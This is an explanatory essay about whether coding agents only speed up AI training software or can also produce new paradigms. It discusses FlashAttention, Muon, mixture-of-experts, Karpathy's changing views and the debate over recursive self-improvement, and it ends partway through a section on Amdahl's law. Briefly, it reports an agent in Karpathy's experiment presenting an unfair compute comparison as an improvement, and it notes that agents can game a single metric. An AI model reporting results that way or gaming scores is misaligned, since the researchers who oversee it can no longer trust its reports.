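# Using AI to write code for AI systems: performance gains versus new paradigms

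## The software behind an AI model, and what would count as a new paradigm

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from text, and building one is mostly software work. Engineers write code that spreads the work over thousands of chips, adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters), and later runs the finished model for users. AI companies now hand much of this programming to coding agents, which are language models that write, run, test and revise code over many steps with little human help. The agents have made the software much faster. Researchers disagree about whether agents can also find new ways of building AI on the scale of the Transformer. Google researchers published that network design in 2017, and most large language models still use it.

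Part of the disagreement is about words. Different researchers call the same work invention or engineering, and people use "new" in at least three senses. Separating these meanings requires some knowledge of what the software consists of.

### The training stack, from the chip up

The training stack is all the software that uses data and chips to train a model and then runs it. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a convenient example, covering nearly every layer of the stack behind two large models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

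The software runs on a chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), whose speed is usually limited by its memory. The A100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory that moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Next to each of its 108 processing units is 192 kilobytes of faster memory, with a speed of roughly 19 terabytes a second. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *FlashAttention* that arithmetic has sped up more than memory has, so most operations in a Transformer are now limited by how fast memory can supply data.

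A kernel is a small low-level program that performs one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. It copies its inputs from main memory to fast memory, calculates, and writes the answer back. Two kernels that compute the same thing can differ several-fold in running time, depending on how often they move data to and from main memory. Programmers often reduce these transfers by fusing several operations into one kernel, which copies the data in and out only once. The DeepSeek-V4 design would have required hundreds of small operations, and the company's engineers replaced most of them with fused kernels.

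No single chip can hold a model of this size. Distributed training code splits the model and the data over many chips and moves intermediate results between them. Here too, engineers often gain speed by reducing the time chips spend waiting. DeepSeek's engineers had chips send one batch of results while calculating the next, and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in ordinary use of the model.

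The training recipe sits above the infrastructure software and consists of the choices that determine what a model learns from a given amount of compute. These include details of the architecture, the order of the data, the settings and schedules, and the optimiser, which is the rule for turning each error into a small change to the parameters. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

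The architecture is the layout of the calculation. In a Transformer, layers of attention, which let each token use information from the others, alternate with layers that process each token separately. The learning method, which is more basic than the architecture, is what the model learns from and how. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text, the loss measures how badly it predicted, and the optimiser slightly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Later stages of training use other signals, such as a reward for a correct answer.

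### What a coding agent does

A person gives the agent a goal, such as speeding up a kernel without changing its output, along with access to the code and a machine to run it on. The language model reads the relevant files and writes a change. The surrounding software runs the changed program and returns the result as text, such as an error message, a failed test, or a time in milliseconds. The model reads the result and revises the code. These steps repeat until the code meets the goal or the budget runs out.

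The loop works best when a program can score the results without human judgement. Scoring a kernel takes seconds, but scoring a training recipe requires a training run, which may take minutes on a toy model and weeks on a large one.

Writing code is only part of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Coding agents were first used in experiment design, where researchers write and debug the code. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks at the time mostly tested software engineering, and did much less to test how well AI generates ideas or chooses among them.

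### Three levels of improvement

| Level | What changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Performance engineering | How long the code takes, or how much hardware it needs | Is the output unchanged? |
| Better recipe, same method | What the model learns from given compute | Is the loss lower at fixed compute? |
| New paradigm | The basic method of learning or computing | Does it open a new line of improvements? |

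The standard unit for the fixed-compute test is the compute multiplier. If an old method needs C_old arithmetic operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs C_new, the multiplier is C_old / C_new, so a multiplier of 2 means the new method reaches the same loss with half the compute. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, call this "efficiency leverage" and use it to compare two kinds of network. In their main check, a network that used 0.85 billion parameters per token matched an ordinary one with 6.1 billion after both had trained on the same trillion tokens, which gives a multiplier of over 7.

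A multiplier can vary with scale. Researchers commonly model loss as a power of compute, L = αC^(−β), where α and β are constants fitted to experiments. If the old and new methods have the same exponent β, the multiplier is (α_old/α_new)^(1/β) at every compute budget. If the new method has a larger exponent, its advantage grows with compute, so a test on small models will understate the advantage at larger scales. If its exponent is smaller, the advantage shrinks as compute grows. A reported multiplier is therefore incomplete without the scale of the experiment.

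The tests look clean in a table. Real cases are messier.

### FlashAttention: when is the output the same?

Attention on a text of N tokens starts from three matrices, Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns. It computes a table of scores S = QKᵀ, uses the softmax function to turn each row of S into weights that add up to one, giving P, and returns O = PV. The standard code writes S and P to slow main memory and reads them back. This is a problem because each has N × N entries. In the small language model GPT-2, with N = 1,024 and d = 64, each is sixteen times as large as Q.

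Dao and colleagues found a way to avoid writing the attention scores out to slower memory. Their kernel loads K and V into fast memory block by block. For each row of Q, it tracks the largest score so far and the sum of the exponentials that the softmax needs. When a new block contains a larger score, the kernel rescales what it has accumulated. After the last block, the result equals that of the ordinary softmax. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. In that pass, the kernel recomputes the scores instead of fetching them from memory. In one measurement on GPT-2, the kernel performed 75.2 billion operations instead of 66.6 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

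Dao and colleagues prove that FlashAttention returns exactly the same output as ordinary attention, so it counts as performance engineering under the unchanged-output test. It is still more than routine cleanup, because it is a different algorithm. Its two main ingredients, working in blocks and recomputing values instead of storing them, were both already well established.

FlashAttention also led to better models, because the memory it saved let researchers train on longer texts. A Transformer reading sequences of 16,000 tokens became the first to beat chance on Path-X, a test of long-range connections, with 61.4% accuracy. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits FlashAttention and its successors with "a shift in perspective" because they treat the hardware as a first-class constraint. FlashAttention did open a new line of improvements in kernels, but "performance engineering"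 remains a better label for it than "new paradigm". The model still learned the same function by the same method, and the gain in quality came from how people used the savings.

The word "exactly" also needs a qualification, because computers round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on how the code arranges its sums. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) examines a failure that had puzzled users for over two years. When GPT-2 was trained with FlashAttention in a common 16-bit number format, training ran normally for several thousand steps, and then the loss exploded. Training stayed stable with standard attention or with 32-bit numbers. Qiu and Yao traced the failure to the rounding of O, whose errors leaned in one direction and so added up instead of cancelling. The failure persisted when they switched off the block-by-block method, but computing O alone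 in 32 bits fixed it.

At the other extreme, DeepSeek's engineers wrote kernels that give bit-for-bit identical results for a token wherever it appears in a batch, which meant replacing some standard speed optimizations. Few projects need this level of consistency. A workable rule is that the output counts as unchanged if the code computes the same mathematical function and the rounding differences don't harm training. The second condition matters for judging agents, because a short check on random inputs would not have caught a failure that took thousands of steps to appear.

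### Muon: what is "fixed compute"?

AdamW, the optimiser the field has used for most of the last decade, handles each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of the parameter's gradient (how steeply, and in which direction, the loss changes) and of the gradient's square, and uses both to scale each step. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimiser of the same name that handles a whole matrix of parameters at once. The averaged gradient M, like any matrix, factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds their strengths. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, which keeps a few strong directions from dominating the step. Computing the factors exactly would be slow, so Muon applies a short polynomial formula several times, which takes only matrix multiplications, the operation GPUs do best.

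Muon fails the unchanged-output test because training with it produces different parameters. It is a recipe improvement, since it keeps the same network architecture, data and goal of predicting text, and it should be judged by the size of its compute multiplier.

The answers vary widely. Jordan and colleagues report more than 30% better use of data for under 3% extra time. In the blog post *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle cites a multiplier of about 2, found by Liu and colleagues. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that such figures were partly due to weak baselines, so in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* they tuned eleven optimisers with equal care. The speedup of Muon and its relatives over AdamW was at most 1.4 times on models with 0.1 billion parameters, and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They also got a twofold speedup for AdamW itself by adjusting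 only the learning rate of a baseline that many earlier papers had copied, so a comparison with a poorly tuned baseline can show a multiplier of 2 even when the new optimiser is no better.

That doesn't settle how Muon performs on large models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained networks of up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA. They found that Muon kept performing well with very large batches of data, up to 100 million tokens per training step, while AdamW got worse. Companies use large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so this could matter more in practice than the multiplier on a small model.

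Which optimiser wins also depends on what is held fixed. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon and AdamW on a single A100. Muon won every comparison at equal data, but at equal training time AdamW came out 3 to 7% ahead on both language models, because the Muon step took up more than half of the training time. These were tiny models (18 and 34 million parameters) running unoptimised Muon kernels, and Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying the time result to large models. Whether this recipe change helps therefore depends on how good the kernels are.

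Muon's benefit also depends on the distributed training code. Standard training software splits each matrix across chips, which suits AdamW, but Muon needs the whole matrix. Khona and colleagues and the DeepSeek engineers both had to write new code that assigns entire matrices to chips and balances the load. A recipe improvement therefore often produces a gain only after someone has done the performance engineering, even though the two are easy to distinguish in principle. From here on, "fixed compute" means a fixed number of arithmetic operations, and comparisons by data or clock time are labeled as such.

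Muon may have opened a new line of research. Khona and colleagues list ten variants, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the claimed twofold saving as "a qualitative shift". But the test for a new paradigm has to require more than many follow-up papers, because almost any successful idea would meet that standard.

### Mixture-of-experts, the Transformer and reasoning models

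An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small sub-networks, called "experts", and a gate that selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, weighted by the gate. This lets a model have far more parameters than it uses for each token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them, about 3%, per token.

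The idea of a mixture of experts dates from 1991. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues made it practical on modern hardware, and much of their work was low in the software stack. GPUs handle branching poorly, each expert sees only a small part of the data, and communication between chips can outweigh the savings in compute. After they dealt with these problems, a model with 4,096 experts, four of them active at a time, had 24% lower perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) than models with about the same compute per token. They built it from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer appeared later that year, and researchers added the expert layers to it with little change.

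Mixture-of-experts is the hardest case to place. It now has its own line of research, with laws for the best number and size of experts. Tian and colleagues call it a leading paradigm and find that its compute multiplier grows with the compute budget. But *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent. On balance, mixture-of-experts belongs at the top of the recipe level, because it replaces one component, works in two quite different architectures, and doesn't change how the model learns. It would also be reasonable to set a lower threshold for a new paradigm and count it as one.

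The Transformer changed more. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, which leaves a GPU mostly idle during training. A Transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once and uses attention to connect them. It too used existing parts, since translation systems already had attention as an add-on, and its gain can be expressed as a compute multiplier like any other. It stands apart because so much later work would make no sense without it. FlashAttention speeds up attention, which was a marginal operation before 2017. So do the two compressed forms of attention in DeepSeek-V4, which is still built on the Transformer. How much of AI's progress came from this one idea is contested.

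Reinforcement learning on reasoning changes the learning method and can leave the architecture unchanged. The model writes out its working before it answers, a program or a second model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The training signal is success at a task rather than the next word in existing text. Loss at fixed compute is a poor measure of the gain, because predicting text is no longer the goal. The method also gave developers something new to scale, because a model can do better on a hard problem by writing more before it answers. *DeepSeek-V4* calls this "a new paradigm of test-time scaling" and explains that the company redesigned attention because long reasoning makes the resources attention needs a pressing problem again.

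From here on, "new paradigm" means an idea that changes the basic method of learning or computing and that later improvements depend on. The Transformer qualifies. Reinforcement learning on reasoning does too, though a little less clearly, since it normally starts from a model that has been through ordinary pretraining. FlashAttention, Muon and mixture-of-experts all led to later work but didn't change the basic method. Nobody can apply this definition on the day of a discovery, because it depends on what comes later. In 2017, for example, the Transformer was a better translation model, and the improvements that depend on it hadn't been made yet.

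### Three meanings of "new"

When people ask whether AI can produce anything new, they may mean that the result was absent from the model's training data. A fast kernel for a chip that came out after the model's training ended is new in this sense, even if an experienced engineer would find it routine. Outsiders can seldom verify whether a result was in the training data, because companies rarely publish what data they used to train their models.

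A stricter meaning of "new" is that the result was unknown to the field. A literature search can partly test this, but the answer depends on how closely one compares the new result with earlier work. Muon's update rule was new in 2024, but Khona and colleagues show that Shampoo, an older optimiser, gives the same update when its running averages are switched off. The polynomial trick was also older. Most advances in the training stack seem to combine known ingredients when examined closely, whoever makes them. From here on, "new" on its own means unknown to the field, even if the ingredients were known.

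The most demanding meaning, paradigm-changing, is less closely tied to the other two than one might expect. Reinforcement learning was decades old and described in many textbooks when it gave rise to reasoning models. An idea can be in every model's training data and still change the field when someone gets it to work at scale. Conversely, an agent that independently finds a method published a month after its training ended has gone beyond its training data without adding to what the field knows.

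## The view that AI speeds up code but does not find new paradigms

Some researchers who use coding agents every day find them good at improving software but poor at coming up with the ideas behind it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, made the best-known statement of this view but has since taken back part of it.

### Nanochat and the October 2025 interview

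In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT-style chatbot for as little as $100. He wrote nearly all of it by hand. He had tried the coding agents Claude Code and Codex a few times and found them "net unhelpful", Gizmodo reported.

When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why, Karpathy took his main example from the distributed training code. Nanochat trains on eight GPUs, which have to combine their gradients before each update. Programmers usually leave this to a standard PyTorch wrapper, which starts exchanging gradients while the backward pass is still running. Karpathy had written his own routine inside the optimiser instead, but the agents kept trying to bring the wrapper back. They also called outdated library functions and added error handling that suited a commercial product but wasn't needed in nanochat.

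Agents did help with two parts of the project: a routine report and a Rust rewrite of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Karpathy was still learning Rust, but he fully understood the Python version and had tests to catch mistakes, and the web is full of Rust code to learn from.

Patel pointed out that most stories of a sudden leap to superintelligence depend on AI automating AI research. Karpathy replied that his own timelines were longer because agents were "not very good at code that has never been written before", which is what people are trying to write when they build new models. He thought agents that could work like an employee were about a decade away, in a passage quoted in *Andrej Karpathy* (Willison, 2025).

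The examples don't fully support that sentence. Nanochat contained little that was new to the field. Patel asked about improvements that anyone could look up, such as RoPE, a method for encoding each token's position in a Transformer. Karpathy answered that the agents knew about such things but couldn't fit them into a codebase with its own style and assumptions. So the agents failed to arrange known parts in an unfamiliar way, and an agent could overcome that problem without ever inventing anything.

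### What Karpathy took back

The Decoder reported that by January 2026 Andrej Karpathy was programming mostly in English and called the change a "net huge improvement", though he also predicted a flood of code that was almost right. On February 26 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", as quoted in Willison's *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*. He attributed the change to higher quality, better coherence over long tasks, and tenacity.

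Karpathy was less positive about agents' ideas. Around the same time, he ran eight agents on nanochat, four Claude and four Codex, each with its own GPU. Rhodes's *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* describes the task, which was to remove a function that limits the size of the network's raw output scores without making the model worse. Karpathy tried the agents as independent researchers, and also as juniors taking orders from a "chief scientist" agent. They ran in parallel without trouble and carried out clear instructions well, but their experiments were poor because they skipped strong baselines and didn't control for running time or compute. One agent reported that a wider network reached a lower loss, which is unsurprising because a wider network does more arithmetic on every token. Karpathy concluded that agents "don't creatively generate" good ideas.

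In March 2026 Karpathy let a single agent experiment on a small model's training code for two days, and Fortune (2026) reports that the changes it found cut a larger model's training time by 11%. Many of the changes only tuned existing settings. In a comment from that month, reproduced in *Any human endeavor that can be objectively verified in some environment*, Karpathy described the models as "cagy" when a problem was too open-ended. But he attributed the lack of novel research to "half capability issue and half skill issue", where the skill is that of the people giving the instructions. He also expected every leading lab to automate research this way, and told followers that although the codebases would be far larger than his, the remaining work was "just engineering" (Fortune, 2026). In May he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according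 to Axios.

Karpathy therefore dropped his claim about unfamiliar code but kept a narrower one about ideas, and he became less confident that the models themselves are the obstacle. The October 2025 interview no longer reflects his current view. His later remarks don't settle whether AI can produce new ideas. In June 2026, writing about Claude Fable 5, he listed "giant research projects" among the things a person could now ask for, but he didn't address whether the ideas in them would be new.

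### The argument step by step

The reasons that Karpathy and others give fit together into an argument:

1. Models do best at what is frequent in their training data.
2. Automated search succeeds where an automatic score, such as a running time or a loss, is cheap, quick and faithful.
3. A new paradigm often starts out worse than the well-tuned method it will replace, so short tests reject it.
4. Agents therefore improve what exists.

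### Familiar code

Nanochat is the main evidence for the first premise, since the agents did well on Rust and routine code but badly on Karpathy's unusual design. Karpathy attributed this to models relying too heavily on what they have memorised, and thought they would be better off with less knowledge and a stronger "cognitive core". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, that knowledge tends to hinder models, and thought that if it does, the problem is how they use it.

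A stronger objection is that agents became much better at long and difficult programming tasks between October and December 2025, although unusual code did not become common on the web in that time. A likely reason is reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which Karpathy himself described that December as a major new stage of training. A model that is trained this way and can run its code and read the errors can start from the usual answer and move away from it. How often something appears in the training data then affects the first draft more than the final result.

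The first premise is harder to answer when it is applied to ideas. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, raised the problem in a 2026 interview, Patel's *Grant Sanderson*. A useful link between two distant fields is by nature an unlikely continuation of a text, and ordinary next-token prediction does not obviously reward it. But AI had already found a few such links in mathematics by then. Patel guessed that developers had trained models on problems that could only be solved by connecting two fields, which would reward the unlikely step. The first premise fairly describes a tendency, but training can evidently weaken it.

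### What a program can score

In November 2025 Karpathy listed three conditions under which a model can practise a task. The model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and be rewarded automatically for each attempt. Patel makes a similar point by comparing programming with using websites. It is easy to check whether an order on a shopping site went through, but the site will block anyone who repeats a purchase a thousand times. A programmer, however, can save a project in a fixed state and start hundreds of attempts from it. Because every attempt starts from the same place, any difference in the result comes from what the agent did.

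An AI agent sped up Shopify's software for filling in web page templates without needing a new idea about what the software should do. Tobias Lütke, the company's chief executive, gave the agent a speed test and 974 existing tests of correctness. After about 120 automated experiments, the code ran 53% faster on the benchmark, although hundreds of people had been improving it for 20 years.

The score also has to reflect real improvement, and it can easily mislead. In Karpathy's experiment, the wider network lowered the loss, but the comparison was unfair because the two networks used different amounts of compute. Karpathy expected agents to remain weaker where results are hard to measure. The Decoder quoted him in March 2026 as saying, "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

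The range of things a program can score keeps growing, which weakens this premise. According to Fortune, Karpathy argued that agents can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, including substitutes that take less compute, "such as training a smaller network". Patel mentions that DeepSeek trained one model to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language and another to check the first model's assessments. Sanderson suggests rewarding a proof for needing fewer and simpler concepts, which might capture some of what mathematicians mean by elegance. He also imagines a program that endlessly extends a library of computer-checked mathematics while a second model selects the results worth keeping.

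AI research needs less of this ingenuity than mathematics does, because a better way of building models should eventually lower the loss or improve performance on tasks, and programs can already measure both. The important question is how long the improvement takes to appear.

### Ideas that start out worse

The mathematician Terence Tao used an example from astronomy in another 2026 interview, Patel's *Terence Tao*. Astronomers had spent a millennium adjusting Ptolemy's Earth-centred model to fit their observations. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and got a simpler model, but its predictions were less accurate, so a program that ranked theories by their errors would have rejected it. The model became more accurate than Ptolemy's only after Kepler replaced the circular orbits with ellipses.

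Tao sees a more fundamental difficulty than slow testing, which is that whether an idea is fruitful depends partly on what other people later build on it. He points out that deep learning was a niche subject for a long time. For this reason, he says, judging ideas "may never be something that you can just reinforcement learn".

Sanderson's example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Lagrange first had the idea of studying equations through the symmetries of their solutions. About fifty years later Abel solved a famous problem by proving that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. The teenage Galois developed Lagrange's idea further, but with the problem already solved, it was hard to say exactly what he had added. The academy rejected his papers. Some twenty years after his death Liouville found something in his notes, and about twenty years after that Jordan wrote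 a recognisably modern account. Physicists later used group theory to predict quarks. A program that scored mathematicians by the problems they solved would have given little credit to Lagrange's first step or Galois's theory.

The same thing can happen in machine learning, and the power law for loss, L = αC^(−β), shows how. Measure compute C in multiples of a small test run, so that α is the loss in that test. A new method with a higher α and a larger exponent β starts out behind and catches up at

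C* = (α_new/α_old)^(1/(β_new − β_old)).

Suppose the new method's loss is 10% higher in the small test, and the exponents are 0.06 for the new method and 0.05 for the old. Then C* is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. An agent that tests at any smaller scale and keeps only what lowers the loss will reject the better method. Unequal tuning makes this worse. Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's speed just by adjusting its learning rate, and a new method usually hasn't been tuned as carefully.

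A careful agent could avoid this mistake by testing at several sizes and comparing the slopes. In the example, ten times as much compute would shrink the gap from 10% to about 7.5%, which a good experiment might detect. So the calculation counts against simple searches that rely on one score at one scale, but much less against an agent that can study scaling.

The historical examples are also selective. The Transformer was already a better translation model when it appeared in 2017, so it would have passed a short test. Sanderson himself notes that physicists could tell right away that general relativity was a good theory. Some ideas in AI did have to survive years of poor results, and deep learning is a strong example, but two or three famous cases can't show how often this happens.

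Human judges have made the same mistakes, as when the academy rejected Galois. Science got around this partly because stubborn individuals kept working on ideas that others had dismissed. Patel and Sanderson suggest imitating this by giving different agents different biases. One group could be told to stay with an approach for months even while it performs worse than the standard one. This would use a lot of compute, and someone would still have to decide which underperforming ideas to pursue.

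### Does the conclusion follow?

Tao's experience in early 2026 seemed to support the conclusion. AI had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but nearly all of the 50 had received little earlier attention. In systematic trials, the success rate on any given problem was 1 or 2%. Tao compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres in the air, which can reach the top of a low wall but can't grab a handhold halfway up a cliff and continue from there. In his experience, the tools could try every standard technique but did not invent a new one when those failed.

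Sanderson instead distinguished "lightning bolts", or connections between existing fields, from "mountain building", or creating a whole new theory. He expected many more lightning bolts, but mountain building seemed to him a different skill from the ones models had. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed both, because mathematicians had to develop two large theories before anyone could ask the question that connected them.

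Tao's success rates are for models from early 2026, and a low average doesn't rule out major results. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Patel counts this as a connection between known ideas, which would make it one of Sanderson's lightning bolts. Other cases may be harder to classify, because knowing that an AI solved a problem isn't enough to tell how it did so. Sanderson thought that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem linked to the prime numbers, by connecting known ideas, developing a new theory, or reasoning at great length.

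It is also unclear whether a new paradigm in AI requires entirely new ideas. The Transformer largely combined existing parts. Patel suggests the same of general relativity, which joined special relativity to an existing branch of geometry. If large advances often come from connecting known ideas, an agent that is very good at connecting them might produce such an advance.

Another reason for doubt is that current models don't learn from their own work. Tao noted that a model keeps no memory of a finished problem when it starts a new session. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, regards this as a basic defect. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and that agents must learn continually from experience. Sutton's argument is about intelligence in general, but it is relevant to research,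 where an approach may take years to develop. Agents can partly make up for this by keeping written records. For instance, the plugin Lütke released after the Shopify experiment saves the state of the work to a file. Such records preserve results, but perhaps not the feel for a subject that a researcher develops over years.

The premises support the more limited conclusion that an agent left alone in a loop, keeping whatever improves a short-term score, will mostly improve what exists. Many of the systems people were running in early 2026 worked this way. The premises give much less reason to expect the same of agents that plan experiments across several scales, or of a researcher who picks an unpromising direction and has a hundred agents work on it.

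The conclusion may also matter less than it seems, because on Karpathy's account of past progress, agents that only improve what exists could still be responsible for a large share of future progress. In the October 2025 interview, he described rebuilding a 1989 neural network by Yann LeCun with the methods of 33 years later. The newer algorithms halved its error, and reducing it further took ten times as much data and longer training. He concluded that algorithms, data, hardware and software had contributed about equally, with no single one "winning too much".

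## The view that steady improvement is enough without new paradigms

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued in June 2026 that AI can advance quickly even if agents never find a new paradigm. It is mainly about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and train their own successors. Favaro and Clark also answer the natural objection that choosing what to work on matters most in research and that people still do that part.

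### Rare breakthroughs and automated perspiration

Proponents of this view argue that AI rarely advances through "eureka" moments. They cite the Transformer and mixture-of-experts as examples, and say that ideas this important arrive years apart. A stricter list would replace mixture-of-experts with reinforcement learning on reasoning, but it would still be short. In the years between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

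Agents are good at fixing problems. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. Favaro and Clark argue that AI is automating the perspiration in Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration.

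Scaling takes chips and electricity as well as code. Favaro and Clark write that research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a lab can run and how soon it gets results. Agents can improve the tools, but the lab still has to buy the resources. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling" and says meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. He strongly expects that the recent pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. But if algorithmic progress depends on compute, automating researchers' work without adding chips would help less than the Edison remark suggests.

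Favaro and Clark also have a fallback argument for readers who doubt that AI will ever have good research judgement. They estimate that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. A researcher who leaves the rest to agents can spend nearly all day setting direction, and so steer far more research than before. They conclude that even this cautious reading implies "compounding acceleration".

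Steady improvement is enough only if the present paradigm has room left, small gains add up to large ones, and relying on humans to set the direction does not become the bottleneck. All three conditions are open to doubt.

### How much room is left

*When AI builds itself* includes a scenario in which progress stalls. Favaro and Clark accept that their exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. More compute and data might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the Transformer. A shortage of chips or energy could also stall progress, but overcoming it might not require a new paradigm.

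The first kind of stall is a serious problem for the argument, because the agents would lack the ability they needed to escape it. They could keep tuning the Transformer, but people would have to find its successor. Favaro and Clark think this scenario is unlikely because every capability they can measure has stayed on the same rising curve. That is weak evidence against an S-curve, which also looks exponential before it flattens. Pachocki says that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to quantify, so a plateau in research judgement might not show up in the measurements.

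Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what technical obstacle could prevent superintelligence by 2036. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said the answer depends on how far the Transformer with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Whether that gap is small or large, it could be a problem for the steady-improvement view. If it is small, even a million excellent agents will find little left to improve. If it is large, much of the improvement may be in designs that nobody can reach by adjusting the current one.

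Some well-placed people think the main ideas already exist. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, named Transformers, scaled pretraining and reasoning as the three things that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs. He thought these fundamentals would shape the next decade and more, although he expected diminishing returns from pretraining in 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he replied to Favaro and Clark that AGI "will require new ideas, not just new code optimizations". He credits recent progress to the software and symbolic tools around the models, and thinks pure deep learning has largely stalled. But if adding such tools can restore progress, ordinary engineering can achieve more than his conclusion implies.

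The best evidence that steady improvement still has room to continue comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Reasoning models arrived during those months, so the pace seems to have doubled since then without another publicly known idea as important.

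Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A one-year outlook is also short if large ideas arrive years apart. Faster research may use up a paradigm's remaining improvements sooner, so a lab that doubles its pace might need the next big idea in half the time.

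### Whether small gains add up

In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained why small gains could matter so much. Anthropic counts its "total effective compute", which is its physical computing capacity multiplied by every compute multiplier it has found. Because the multipliers "stack", as Brown put it, each new one increases the value of the earlier ones.

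If n improvements of 10% stack perfectly, they multiply performance by 1.1ⁿ. Twenty-five of them multiply it by nearly 11, as much as one very large idea would. But the gains have to be independent and stay the same size. If each gain is only nine-tenths as large as the one before, starting from 10%, the total multiplier never exceeds about 2.7, however many improvements the agents find.

The gains are often not independent either. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW was much smaller than the twofold gain some researchers had credited to it once AdamW was well tuned. That gain therefore can't be multiplied by the twofold gain from correcting AdamW's learning rate to give a factor of 4.

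Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, raises a more practical difficulty in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He argues that agents are good at improving a single metric such as test loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. In the later stages of training, he says, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without losing the model's other skills. AutoML, which used automated search to find architectures and settings, caused similar excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

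*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a related objection from Cindy Wu, that defining a metric agents can't game is most of the work. Patel replies that the loss on unseen text already measures progress in pretraining. He also suggests tests that don't depend on any one paradigm, such as measuring how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. These would make it harder to mistake a narrow gain for a general one. They don't address Lambert's point about combining many changes in one model, which may be difficult even when everyone agrees on the scores.

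Patel has a better argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Mathematicians want to understand things, so settling thousands of minor conjectures would have limited value to them. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and can use a modest improvement without a theory of why it helps. If so, persistence is worth more in AI research than in mathematics, even if the combined gain is less than the sum of the individual improvements.

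### One person directing many agents

The fallback argument is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If direction-setting takes a fraction f of the work and agents do the rest s times faster, the whole speeds up by

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

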